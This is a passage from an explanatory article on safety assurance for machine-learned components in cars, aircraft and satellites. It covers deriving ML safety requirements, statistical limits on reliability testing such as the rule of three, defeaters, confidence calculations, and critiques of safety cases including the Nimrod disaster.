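| 4. Find hazards that the software introduces | Reviewers read the design and the code | Nobody can read a network's parameters in this way, and retraining can change its behaviour |
| +1. Match confidence to risk | Standards prescribe stricter methods for more critical software | Engineers have less experience of which methods justify confidence, and aviation's standard for ML is still a draft |

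The second and third principles matter most when a team writes ML safety requirements. Two worked examples from York show how to write them and where the intent can be lost.

### From stop signs to a single score

Paterson and colleagues use the example of a car that has to obey stop signs. They begin with the number of missed signs that would be acceptable in 1,000 miles of driving, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then divide this by the number of signs on the route to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. If the limit were one miss in 10,000 miles and the car passed 2,000 signs in that distance, the acceptable chance would be one in 2,000.

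The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the car has many chances to notice it. The frame rate, and the rule by which the car combines results from different frames, determine how many frames the detector has to get right. The car's top speed and its worst braking performance determine how early it must do so. From these factors, Paterson and colleagues arrive at three allocated requirements:

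- SR1: the detector finds any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: the probability that it reports a stop sign where there is none is below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: it places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These requirements depend on the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a false detection in 1% of frames means one about every three seconds. Braking each time would be intolerable, so the figure makes sense only if another component waits for several detections before acting. SR1 is also ambiguous. If the team pools the frames from 100 signs, the detector can reach 95% while missing the same five signs in every frame, which leaves people at the junctions behind those signs unprotected. Applying the 95% to each sign separately would rule this out.

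In the next step, Paterson and colleagues combine all three requirements into one ML safety requirement, MLR1: the detector's "mean average precision" for stop signs shall be at least 0.90. Developers of object detectors commonly use this score. They calculate it as follows:

1. The detector draws boxes and gives each one a confidence. The developers compare each box with the labelled box by dividing the area that the two boxes share by the total area they cover together. This ratio is the "intersection over union". A box counts as correct if the ratio is above a chosen threshold, often 0.5.
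2. They go through the boxes from the most to the least confident. At each point they work out the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and the recall, which is the share of real signs found so far.
3. They plot precision against recall. The area under the curve is the average precision. For several kinds of object, they take the mean of these areas, and for stop signs alone the mean is the same as the single area.

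Suppose the test images contain 1,000 appearances of a stop sign. A detector finds 920 of them, draws no false boxes, and misses the other 80 at any confidence threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.92, where the precision-recall curve stops. The area under the curve is 1 × 0.92 = 0.92, so the detector meets MLR1. But it misses 8% of the appearances, and SR1 allows only 5%.

Raising the pass mark to 0.95 would partly fix this. Precision cannot exceed 1, so a detector with an average precision of 0.95 must reach a recall of at least 0.95 at some confidence setting. But that setting may produce many false boxes, and the score does not determine which setting the car will use.

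The score does not guarantee SR2 either, because SR2 limits false detections per frame, while precision is the share of detections that are correct. Suppose a detector finds 95% of signs and reports a false one in 0.5% of frames, which satisfies SR2. In a test set of 10,000 frames with one sign each, it makes 9,500 correct detections and 50 false ones, so its precision is 99.5%. On a road where only 100 of 10,000 frames contain a sign, it makes 95 correct detections and 50 false ones. Its precision falls to about 66% because signs are rarer, although its error rates are unchanged.

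SR3 is harder still, because it concerns metres on the road, while the overlap of boxes concerns areas in an image. If the car judges distance by a sign's apparent size, a box with sides 29% too short makes a sign at 80 metres seem to be 113 metres away. That box still covers half the area of the true one, which is often enough to count as correct. To keep the error within 1.2 metres at that distance, the overlap would have to be about 0.97, but MLR1 contains no overlap threshold.

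Paterson and colleagues accept that MLR1 needs a justification. They propose to calculate distances from the development images and show that an overlap which violates the limit on mean average precision also violates SR3. This would mean that MLR1 is not needlessly strict, because a detector that fails it would also violate SR3. The proposed check does not establish what a safety argument needs, which is that MLR1 is strict enough for every detector that passes it to satisfy SR3.

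The example is only an illustration, and Paterson and colleagues themselves write that a single value can rarely define safe performance. A team could avoid the problem here by testing the allocated requirements more directly. It could count missed signs and false detections in labelled frames, and compare the model's estimated positions with the signs' real positions if it has measured them. Mean average precision would still be useful for comparing candidate models during development.

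### From lane departure to model accuracy

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) follows a longer chain and gives more of the numbers. The car in the study keeps to the centre of its lane on an American highway at a constant 31 metres a second, or about 112 km/h. A neural network finds the lane markings in each camera frame. A tracker uses the markings to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers.

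Shahbeigi and colleagues start with a requirement of the kind that engineers write for ordinary software: when lane markings are visible, the detector shall send their positions to the tracker. A network will sometimes get the positions wrong, and the requirement doesn't specify how often or for how long this is acceptable. They therefore write requirements for the ML component using a template that covers the context within the ODD, the condition, the metric, the limit on the metric, the number of frames over which the limit applies, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence in that figure.

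| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole car | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a probability of failure below 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour |
| Perception | The error in the car's estimated sideways position does not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a probability of failure of 4.7 × 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour |
| Perception | The tracker does not extrapolate from old markings for more than 0.94 seconds |
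| ML component | Limits on position errors, false markings and missed markings, and fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, and a mean squared error below "0.66 m" |

The upper part of the chain follows from the physical situation. The car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane 3.7 metres, so a centred car has 0.95 metres to spare on each side, and an error of 0.66 metres alone does not take it out of its lane. A brief error also matters less than a lasting one, since the car needs time to drift. When the network finds no markings, the tracker can briefly use the previous ones. Shahbeigi and colleagues convert the limit of 0.94 seconds to 94 frames, which implies a camera rate of 100 frames a second. At that rate, the 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels about 44 metres.

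At the component level, the team has to consider which errors could move the estimated centre of the lane. A false marking close to the car is more dangerous than one far away, and missing the markings on one side for a while can shift the estimate sideways. Shahbeigi and colleagues chose a threshold of 30 centimetres to keep the component from mistaking debris or scraps of worn paint for markings, and they intend to refine it with tests.

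The model's developers then need limits on scores they can calculate from a test set. The step from "no more than 143 frames in a row" to "accuracy of at least 0.889" is the most difficult in the chain, because accuracy is the proportion of results that are correct and doesn't depend on their order. A detector that is wrong in every tenth frame and one that is wrong for an unbroken tenth of the journey are both 90% accurate.

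### Testing the chain

To derive the model's requirement from the system's, Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that successive frames resemble one another, so that each further error in a run is 1.05 times as likely as the one before. The probability of a run of 143 errors must stay below 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. They calculate that the probability of the first error must therefore be below 0.027, which requires an accuracy of at least 0.973.

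They leave the full derivation to a later paper, but we can reproduce 0.027 by multiplying the 143 probabilities together:

*P* × 1.05*P* × 1.05<sup>2</sup>*P* × … × 1.05<sup>142</sup>*P* = 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup>.

With *P* = 0.027, the factors exceed 1 from the 76th frame onwards, which is impossible for probabilities, and the last one is about 27. If we cap the factors at 1, the same assumption allows a much larger error rate. The table compares this with the two extremes, in which errors do not persist at all or never end.

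| Assumption about errors | Highest permitted probability of an error in a frame |
|---|---|
| Errors in successive frames are independent | 0.86 |
| Each is 1.05 times as likely as the last, up to a maximum of 1 | 0.24 |
| Each is 1.05 times as likely as the last, with no maximum | 0.027 |
| The first error persists for all 143 frames | 0.0000000006 |

The permitted error rate therefore depends almost entirely on how errors persist, but Shahbeigi and colleagues give no measurements to support the factor of 1.05. For the last row, they explain that a gap in the training data can make a network fail for as long as the same conditions continue. They write that developers must remove such failures because no statistical target can deal with them. If developers can reproduce a failure during validation, their earlier assumptions are invalid and they have to repeat the safety process.

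Shahbeigi and colleagues lower the final requirement from the calculated 0.973 to 0.889 after balancing that figure against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results". This roughly quadruples the permitted error rate, from 2.7% to 11.1%. The rest of the car may well compensate for the extra errors, but they do not name the mitigations or estimate their effect, so a reader cannot tell why the figure should be 0.889 rather than 0.85 or 0.93.

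The limits on recall and precision come from a separate calculation, which uses the stricter error rate of 0.027 and a limit of 0.798 on the proportion of frames without a detection. The 0.798 limit is the 94th root of 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, so deriving it requires frames to be independent, while 0.027 comes from assuming that they are dependent.

The accuracy requirement also has no effect. A model with recall above 0.910 misses fewer than 9% of markings, and if its precision is above 0.995, fewer than 0.5% of its detections are false. Its accuracy must therefore be above 0.905, so it always meets the required 0.889. But such a model could make errors in more than 9% of cases, over three times the 2.7% from which Shahbeigi and colleagues derived the limits.

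A separate requirement for position errors limits the mean squared error to 0.66 metres, but a mean squared error is in square metres because it averages squared distances. If the position is wrong by 0.8 metres in every frame, the mean squared error is 0.64, which is below 0.66. The model would pass even though every error exceeds the 0.66 metres in the perception requirement.

Taking the square root of the mean squared error would correct the units, but the result would still be an average. Suppose a team tests the detector on 10,000 frames, or 100 seconds of driving. The error is 2 metres for 200 frames in a row and 0.1 metres in the rest. The mean squared error is about 0.09 square metres, and its square root is 0.3 metres, well inside the limit. But the error stays at three times the permitted size for two seconds, long enough for the car to enter the next lane.

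Even so, Shahbeigi and colleagues published the whole chain with a pointer from each step to its justification, which few others have attempted. Readers can therefore find the weak steps. The chain supports the claim that a team can trace a requirement from the car to the model, but it does not yet support the particular numbers it reaches for the model.

### What a sound derivation would contain

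An aviation example shows what the missing step could look like. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers an aircraft with a camera that looks for "no entry" signs while the aircraft taxis, and warns the pilots if they approach one. Aviation standards deliberately set no probability of failure for conventional software and rely on a rigorous development process instead. Pai expects regulators to want such a figure for ML components as well as the process, and derives one in steps that a reader can repeat:

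- The safety assessment permits a probability of 4 in 10,000 per flight that the detector fails to confirm a sign. An aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the figure to 2 in 10,000.
- The detector must work from 85 metres away. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the three seconds in which the pilot reacts, and 20 metres while it brakes. This leaves roughly 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, and the detector processes 12 images.
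- The component confirms a sign if it has found one in at least six of the 12 images. It therefore misses a sign if the network fails on seven or more.
- If the network fails on each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of missing the sign is the sum of C(12, *i*) × *p*<sup>*i*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>12 − *i*</sup> for *i* from 7 to 12, where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12.

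The sum reaches 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, where the probability of missing a sign is about 1 in 20,000, a quarter of the limit. The developers therefore have to show a recall of at least 0.9 on individual images.

This is almost the same number as in MLR1, but a reader can see what it depends on. If the component needed eight detections out of 12 instead of six, the network would have to be better. The weakest assumption is that misses in different images are independent. If glare that hides the sign in one image hides it in all 12, a network with *p* = 0.1 misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai states this assumption, so a critic can ask for evidence for it. The derivation covers only missed signs, and Pai leaves a thorough validation of the method to future work.

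A similar derivation for the lane detector would begin by recording how long its errors last on real roads, since the result depends heavily on persistence. The team would then use the same assumptions about persistence for every limit. If it wanted to lower the required accuracy from 0.973 to 0.889, it would have to name the mechanism that makes this safe, such as a second sensor, and show how many of the extra errors it catches. The team would also have to convert the hourly limit into a limit on the probability of one run of errors, because at 100 frames a second an hour contains 360,000 frames in which a run could begin.

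The model's test could also stay closer to the perception requirement. The team could report every run of frames in which the position error exceeds 0.66 metres instead of reporting a mean. It could then check that no run lasts longer than 143 frames. No feasible test drive is long enough to demonstrate a rate near 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour, but a single run over the limit would show that something is wrong. Under AMLAS, all this reasoning would help support claim G2.3, that the ML safety requirements are a valid development of the allocated ones.

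### Performance and robustness

A performance requirement sets a pass mark, such as a recall of 0.9, and a robustness requirement sets the range of conditions in which the model must reach it. For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues' robustness requirement, MLR2, is that the detector must satisfy MLR1 over the following features and values.

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
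| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | No glare, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

These values make 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, although some, such as strong glare in thick fog, will hardly ever occur. MLR2 must apply to each condition separately, because a good overall score can hide a complete failure in high fog, just as it could hide missed wheelchair users.

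Domain experts choose the features and their ranges, and must justify each omission. The survey by Shahbeigi and Hawkins found no agreed formal definition of robustness. Much research covers only small disturbances, such as random noise in an image, which may have little to do with road conditions. Hu and others propose that if a human driver can still recognise an object after some change to the image, the model should too. This gives the team a limit from outside the model, but a camera may also fail in conditions that do not bother people.

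To test the detector in fog, Paterson and colleagues suggest DeepCert, a tool that adds artificial fog of increasing strength to the test images. In their illustration, the detector falls below the pass mark of 0.90 once the strength exceeds 0.5. If the fog in normal operation is always weaker than that, the team can argue that the detector is robust enough. But weather services report fog as visibility in metres. Somebody still has to establish what a strength of 0.5 would mean to a driver, so the semantic gap recurs in the test.

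Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the ODD into "partial operational domains", each a specific set of conditions, and attach performance requirements to them rather than treating performance and robustness separately. The first might be a dry highway in sunshine. The team writes requirements for it, then adds the same highway in rain, and continues until the domains together cover every condition that affects the model. It leaves out conditions that make no difference, perhaps the air temperature, but records them so that a reviewer can check that nobody forgot them. Adding conditions one at a time can also expose unexpected failures. This approach suits the lane detector because a limit that is safe on a dry road may be too loose on a wet one, where the car has less grip to correct its course.

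### From the model to its data

A model can learn to cope with rain only if its training data include rain, and a test can reveal a weakness in rain only if the test data do. Robustness requirements therefore lead directly to requirements for the data. For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues give at least one for each of the four properties in AMLAS, and describe what a team might find when it checks them:

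| Property | Data requirement | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The images represent those from the car's own camera | A different camera took them, but its performance is comparable and its resolution identical |
| Relevance | All road signs in the images are ones found on British roads | The images come from Germany, so the team has to remove those with irrelevant signs |
| Accuracy | Each labelled box contains the whole stop sign, even where something hides part of it | The team trained the labellers and inspected a random sample of their work |
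| Balance | Every sign in the Highway Code appears equally often | Some wildlife warnings were rare, so the team merged them into one class, and it removed surplus speed limit signs |
| Completeness | The data include every viable combination of the features in MLR2 | There were too few images with heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones |

The completeness requirement has the clearest origin, because the team can trace it through MLR2 to the conditions in which the car will drive. Requiring equal numbers of every sign is harder to justify on safety grounds. Missing a stop sign is more dangerous than missing a deer warning, so the team might well want more examples of stop signs. Merging the wildlife warnings makes the numbers equal, but the model then no longer has to tell those warnings apart. This is harmless if the car should respond to all of them in the same way, but the people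 who manage the data cannot decide that by themselves, because it is a decision about driving.

A balanced data set also contains signs in different proportions from those on the road. As the example of 95 correct and 50 false detections showed, these proportions affect precision. A team that trains on balanced data may therefore need a separate test set with the proportions it expects on the road to interpret the model's precision.

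Judging whether data are "sufficient", "complete" or "balanced" requires something to compare them with. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found only one study in their survey that supplies such a reference. In it, Barzamini and Rahimi collect a domain's concepts and their variations from sources outside the data set, then look for them in the data. The size of the difference indicates how good the data are. This method would reveal that a set of images lacked wheelchairs, provided the sources mentioned them. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) also identifies a need for research on better tools to specify and meet data requirements.

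A team cannot reuse a set of requirements just because the images are similar. The project behind *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) used two ML components. According to the University of York's *Practical guidance*, one runs on board a satellite and detects active fires, and the satellite then alerts the emergency services. The other runs on the ground and maps burnt areas for commercial customers who help with recovery. If the detector misses a fire, help may not come, whereas people have time to correct an error in the map of burnt areas.

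The satellite also waits longer than the car for another chance to detect something it missed. The car captures a stop sign in dozens of frames within seconds. Suppose a single satellite passes over a forest every 12 hours and its detector misses one fire in ten. Each missed fire burns for at least another half day before the satellite can detect it. With 12 evenly spaced satellites, the same detector would have another chance after an hour. The acceptable miss rate therefore depends on the number of satellites and how far a fire can spread between passes. The team tested its detector on the intended hardware in a mission simulator, according to the University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)*. A simulator can measure how long an alert takes to arrive, but firefighters have to judge how late it can arrive and still be useful.

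## How much evidence is enough, and do assurance cases work?

In the worked example on pedestrian deaths, the detector could miss no more than one person in 200,000. That limit is an acceptance criterion, which defines how much risk is tolerable. To decide how much testing to demand, an assessor also needs an evidence criterion, which defines how much evidence, and of what kind, is enough to accept that the detector meets the limit.

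In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show that no feasible test could confirm that a system meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They still find the limit reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and the system is only one of many critical systems on board.

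### The rule of three

Suppose a detector fails on each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. It passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the detector passes 100 trials in a row about 90% of the time, so a clean run of 100 is very weak evidence of a lower failure rate. It passes 3,000 in a row only about 5% of the time. A tester who sees 3,000 successes and no failures can therefore reject a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse with 95% confidence.

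The same reasoning works for any small *p*:

1. Set the chance of a clean run to 5%: (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also holds for failures per hour, with hours of operation in place of trials. The 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. At 50% confidence the multiplier is 0.69, and at 99% it is 4.6. The table shows how long a failure-free test would take with one system running day and night.

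| Claimed limit on failures | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 29 days | 4 months | 6 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 8 years | 34 years | 53 years |
| 1 in 100 million hours (10<sup>−8</sup> per hour) | 7,900 years | 34,000 years | 53,000 years |

The last row is the limit for the lane-keeping car in the previous section. Showing that the car meets this limit would take 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> hours of driving without a failure, or about 34,000 years. A thousand cars driving nonstop would need 34 years. If they had one failure, the total would rise to about 4.7 × 10<sup>8</sup> hours.

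Raising the confidence in a claim takes much less extra testing than strengthening the claim. Going from 95% to 99% confidence lengthens the test by about half, while lowering the claimed failure rate tenfold makes it ten times as long. One test can also support many different statements. After 6,900 trials without a miss, a team can claim with 99.9% confidence that its detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000. From the same trials it can claim fewer than 1 in 200,000, but with only about 3% confidence. A safety case therefore needs to state the confidence as well as the claimed failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, treat each claim and its confidence as a pair. They complain that other engineers had credited them with a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. They argue that the limit depends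 on the system and the evidence available about it.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993. They consider a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Engineers should expect to wait about 114,000 years for the first failure if they test ten copies at once, or 114 years if they test 10,000.

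Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could do better by fixing each fault as it appears. In one experimental program, the probability of failure fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. But each fault is rarer than the one before, so it takes longer to find. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

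Prior knowledge can, in principle, shorten the test. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. An observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees *t* hours without failure should give even odds on another *t* hours without failure. To expect a million failure-free hours after a thousand-hour test, the observer must more or less have expected them before the test began. That belief needs its own justification, and most of the work in a safety case goes into providing it.

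### What a learned component does to the assumptions

The calculation assumes independent trials, a system that stays the same, and test conditions that represent real use. All three assumptions are hard to satisfy for conventional software and usually false for an ML component.

Successive camera frames are nearly identical. Suppose a team tests a detector on a million frames from 1,000 drives and records no failures. If the frames were independent, the rule of three would support a claim of fewer than 3 failures per million frames. But if the conditions that make the detector fail, such as low sun, typically last for a whole drive, the team has effectively run only 1,000 trials and can claim only that the detector fails on fewer than 3 drives in 1,000.

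Developers also keep changing the model. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to be confident that a repair to ordinary software introduced no new fault is to run the program for a long time again. Retraining makes this problem worse because it can change a network's response to any image, including those it used to handle well. If 10,000 cars each drive an hour a day and receive a new model every month, each version accumulates 300,000 hours, which is enough to support a limit of 1 failure in 100,000 hours. That limit is a thousand times weaker than the lane-keeping requirement, and the count of hours starts again with the next version.

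Verification data under AMLAS over-represent difficult cases, so the failure rate measured on them differs from the rate on the road. A team that wants to use the rule of three needs a second, random sample of ordinary driving. That sample goes out of date as new kinds of scooter or road sign appear.

Faster computers do not remove these difficulties. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that simulation had made very long tests practical, and that the main doubts had shifted to whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether it recognises failures. Tests of a detector identify failures by comparing its output with labels. If the labellers overlook one pedestrian in 10,000, and the detector overlooks the same ones, the test will count each of these misses as a success, however long it runs.

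### How engineers decide without the test

Many standards replace the missing test with a prescribed amount of work. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software, 33 of which require independent checking, and 69, 62 and 26 objectives for the next three levels down (Rushby, 2017). Rushby asks what is lost, and how much, when a developer meets only 26 objectives, since the standard gives no measure of the loss. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, has the same gap. Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that its users could not agree on what following the standard implies about the reliability of the resulting system. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but accepts that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

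This kind of work can be combined with a test of practical length. In their 2024 report, Bloomfield and Rushby say that if analysis has made engineers 95% confident that a system contains no faults, and it then runs for *n* hours without failure, they can expect about another 10*n* hours without one. A new aircraft system might need assurance for only 100,000 hours in its first year, when few copies are flying. A test of 10,000 hours would cover that, and the first year's experience would then help to justify the second. Philip Koopman objects to this approach when only testing and experience support it. Bloomfield and Rushby agree with him, and they accept that early users bear a greater risk in any case.

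The method does not work for a component like SMIRK's pedestrian detector, because nobody can be 95% confident that a component has no faults when its own requirement allows it to miss up to 7% of nearby pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider networks too opaque for the analysis needed for this confidence. They would rather place little trust in the network and surround it with simpler components that engineers can analyse. This approach is limited in a car, because a component that checks for missed pedestrians must also perceive the road, and generally needs ML to do so.

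Bloomfield and Rushby's own evidence criterion belongs to a method they call Assurance 2.0. The method builds on the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation and restricts each argument step to one of five types. An author may make a vague claim more specific, replace a claim with an equivalent one, divide it into parts, calculate it from other quantities, or support it directly with evidence. Next to each step, the author writes a "side claim" explaining why the step is valid. In the pump example, the side claim would be that too much and too little insulin are the only dosing hazards, so a reviewer worried about timing would know to object to that claim.

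*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) sets indefeasible confidence as the aim, which it defines as a state in which no credible new information would overturn the judgement that the system is safe. A defeater is a specific doubt that could overturn that judgement. Developers must look for defeaters and either answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The evidence is sufficient when no credible defeater is left.

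This criterion can be applied to any system, but it relies on someone's judgment of which defeaters are credible. Two teams might both report that no credible defeater remains, one after a year of hostile review and the other after an afternoon's discussion. Readers need to know who searched and how before they can give the statement much weight.

### A defeater, raised and answered

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give the example of a small drone and the claim that it can fly safely in the current wind. Their defeater is that there may be unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. With some invented evidence, we can follow the argument to its end:

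- Claim: the drone can fly safely at 100 metres in the current wind.
- Evidence: in flight tests, the drone held its course in winds of up to 10 metres a second. A mast 10 metres high at the launch site now measures 6 metres a second.
- Defeater: the wind at 100 metres may be stronger than the wind at the mast.

Both items of evidence are still true. The defeater is a reason to doubt the step from the mast reading to the claim, so specialists call it an undercutting defeater. A report that the same model of drone crashed yesterday in a lighter wind would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence against the claim itself.

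To answer the defeater, the team has to find out how much stronger the wind could be. By a common rule of thumb, wind at 100 metres is about 1.4 times as strong as at 10 metres over open country, and about 1.8 times as strong over suburbs. The drone would therefore meet wind of about 8.4 metres a second over open country and 10.8 over suburbs. The team can reject the defeater for open country and add the calculation to the case, but it can't do so for suburbs, so the claim has to change. The team might forbid suburban flights unless the mast measures 5 metres a second or less, which keeps the expected wind at 100 metres to about 9.

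A reviewer could then point out that these are average winds, and that a gust round a tower block may briefly exceed 10 metres a second. The team could test the drone in gusts, or keep it away from tall buildings. Either measure leaves some risk from a freak gust. Somebody with the authority to accept that risk has to do so, and the case should record who did and why.

Gohar and colleagues focus mainly on such records. They reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, including how somebody found it, which version of the system it concerns, and what would make the team look at it again. The drone team might note that its answer depends on the drone's weight, so that anyone who later fits a heavier camera knows to reopen the question. Gohar and colleagues tried their documentation cards on two systems but have not yet studied how well other people can use them.

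### Putting a number on the confidence

Some researchers want to go further and calculate how confident a reader should be in the top claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on a small part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The part has seven components, and the claim holds only if all of them do. To reach 95% confidence overall, they needed about 99.3% in each component, since 0.993<sup>7</sup> is about 0.95. If the seven were independent and confidence in each were 95%, overall confidence would be about 70%. With 100 components, reaching 95% overall would require 99.95% in each.

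Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify such figures for judgements about future events. They point out that separate lines of argument might support a claim better than a single chain, since if one failed, another could still hold. They also found that trying to estimate confidence can improve a safety case even when the resulting number is not credible.

A single probability does not distinguish between a claim with mixed evidence and a claim with hardly any. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use a system called Subjective Logic, which does. It divides confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which always add up to 1. With *r* pieces of evidence for a claim and *s* against it, the usual formulas are:

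- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Eight favourable results and none against give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. If a second laboratory also reports eight favourable results, the analyst has to choose how to combine the two reports. The uncertainty falls to 0.11 if the analyst treats them as independent, but stays at 0.2 if the analyst treats them as dependent, perhaps because both laboratories used the same images. The formulas do not determine which treatment is right or what counts as one piece of evidence.

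Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway at NASA made the best-known criticism of such methods. They examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence, altered the examples that each method's inventors had published, and found that every method could produce implausible results. A developer who relies on a calculated confidence value to decide when to stop work could therefore stop too early.

Littlewood and Strigini nevertheless defend using probability in their 2011 article. They argue that people who disagree about which practices give better assurance are already disagreeing about probabilities, so they may as well do it openly. They count it as a benefit if the calculation shows, before a system goes into use, that there is little ground for confidence. Graydon and Holloway's objections apply to particular ways of combining opinions into a total, not to the rule of three, whose inputs are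 counts of trials and failures. For the same reason, Bloomfield and Rushby advise a developer who needs a particular failure probability to state it in the claim and argue for it there, instead of attaching a number to the finished argument.

### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

Researchers have put far more work into building assurance cases than into finding out whether they help. In *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*, a year-long study for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven benefits that people claim for assurance cases and set out the supporting evidence, counter-evidence and caveats for each. The study is a good account of what experienced people believe, but it cannot show how many accidents the method has prevented, because surveys and interviews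 don't compare the same system built with and without a case.

Accident records are little help either. Civil aviation has an excellent record, but its software developers mostly follow DO-178C instead of writing assurance cases. Even a perfect record would support only a modest conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini show that if we knew nothing about a method beforehand and it has succeeded in all of *n* projects, its expected chance of success in the next project is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. And for a target such as 10<sup>−8</sup> failures per hour, nobody knows whether the ten earlier projects met it.

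Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2025). Most relied on review by colleagues, defeaters and checklists. They preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about calculating confidence numerically. The obstacles they mentioned included extra work, poor guidance and doubts about whether the methods can be trusted. The study doesn't show whether the practitioners' confidence is justified.

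In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that the form of a safety case encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons why it is. In traditional hazard analysis, the engineer instead looks for ways the system could cause harm. Leveson also objects that advocates have offered little evidence that safety cases work.

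The Nimrod disaster is the strongest evidence for her view. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, most probably because fuel had reached a hot air duct, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. The Nimrod Review (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had been the best chance to catch the design flaws behind the fire. He judged that it failed mainly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to its customer.

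The rule of three shows how weak that assumption was. If 30 aircraft had each flown 500 hours a year for 30 years without such a fire, the record would total 450,000 hours, enough to claim fewer than 1 fire in 150,000 flying hours. Even that claim would hold only if the aircraft had not changed, but engineers added the in-flight refuelling equipment in the 1980s, long after the Nimrod entered service.

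Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have the people who operate the aircraft write them, and rename them "risk cases" to remind their authors what to look for. Supporters of Assurance 2.0 similarly reply to Leveson that an author who has to search for defeaters has been told to look for reasons why the system is unsafe, as in a hazard analysis. This answers her objection to the form of a safety case, but the person writing the case may still search half-heartedly. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the problems that Assurance 2.0 has not solved. Barrett and colleagues therefore want people from outside the company to take part, with the explicit goal of finding flaws. To help settle the dispute, researchers could plant known flaws in a design, ask some teams to write a safety case and others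 to do only a hazard analysis, and count the flaws each team finds.

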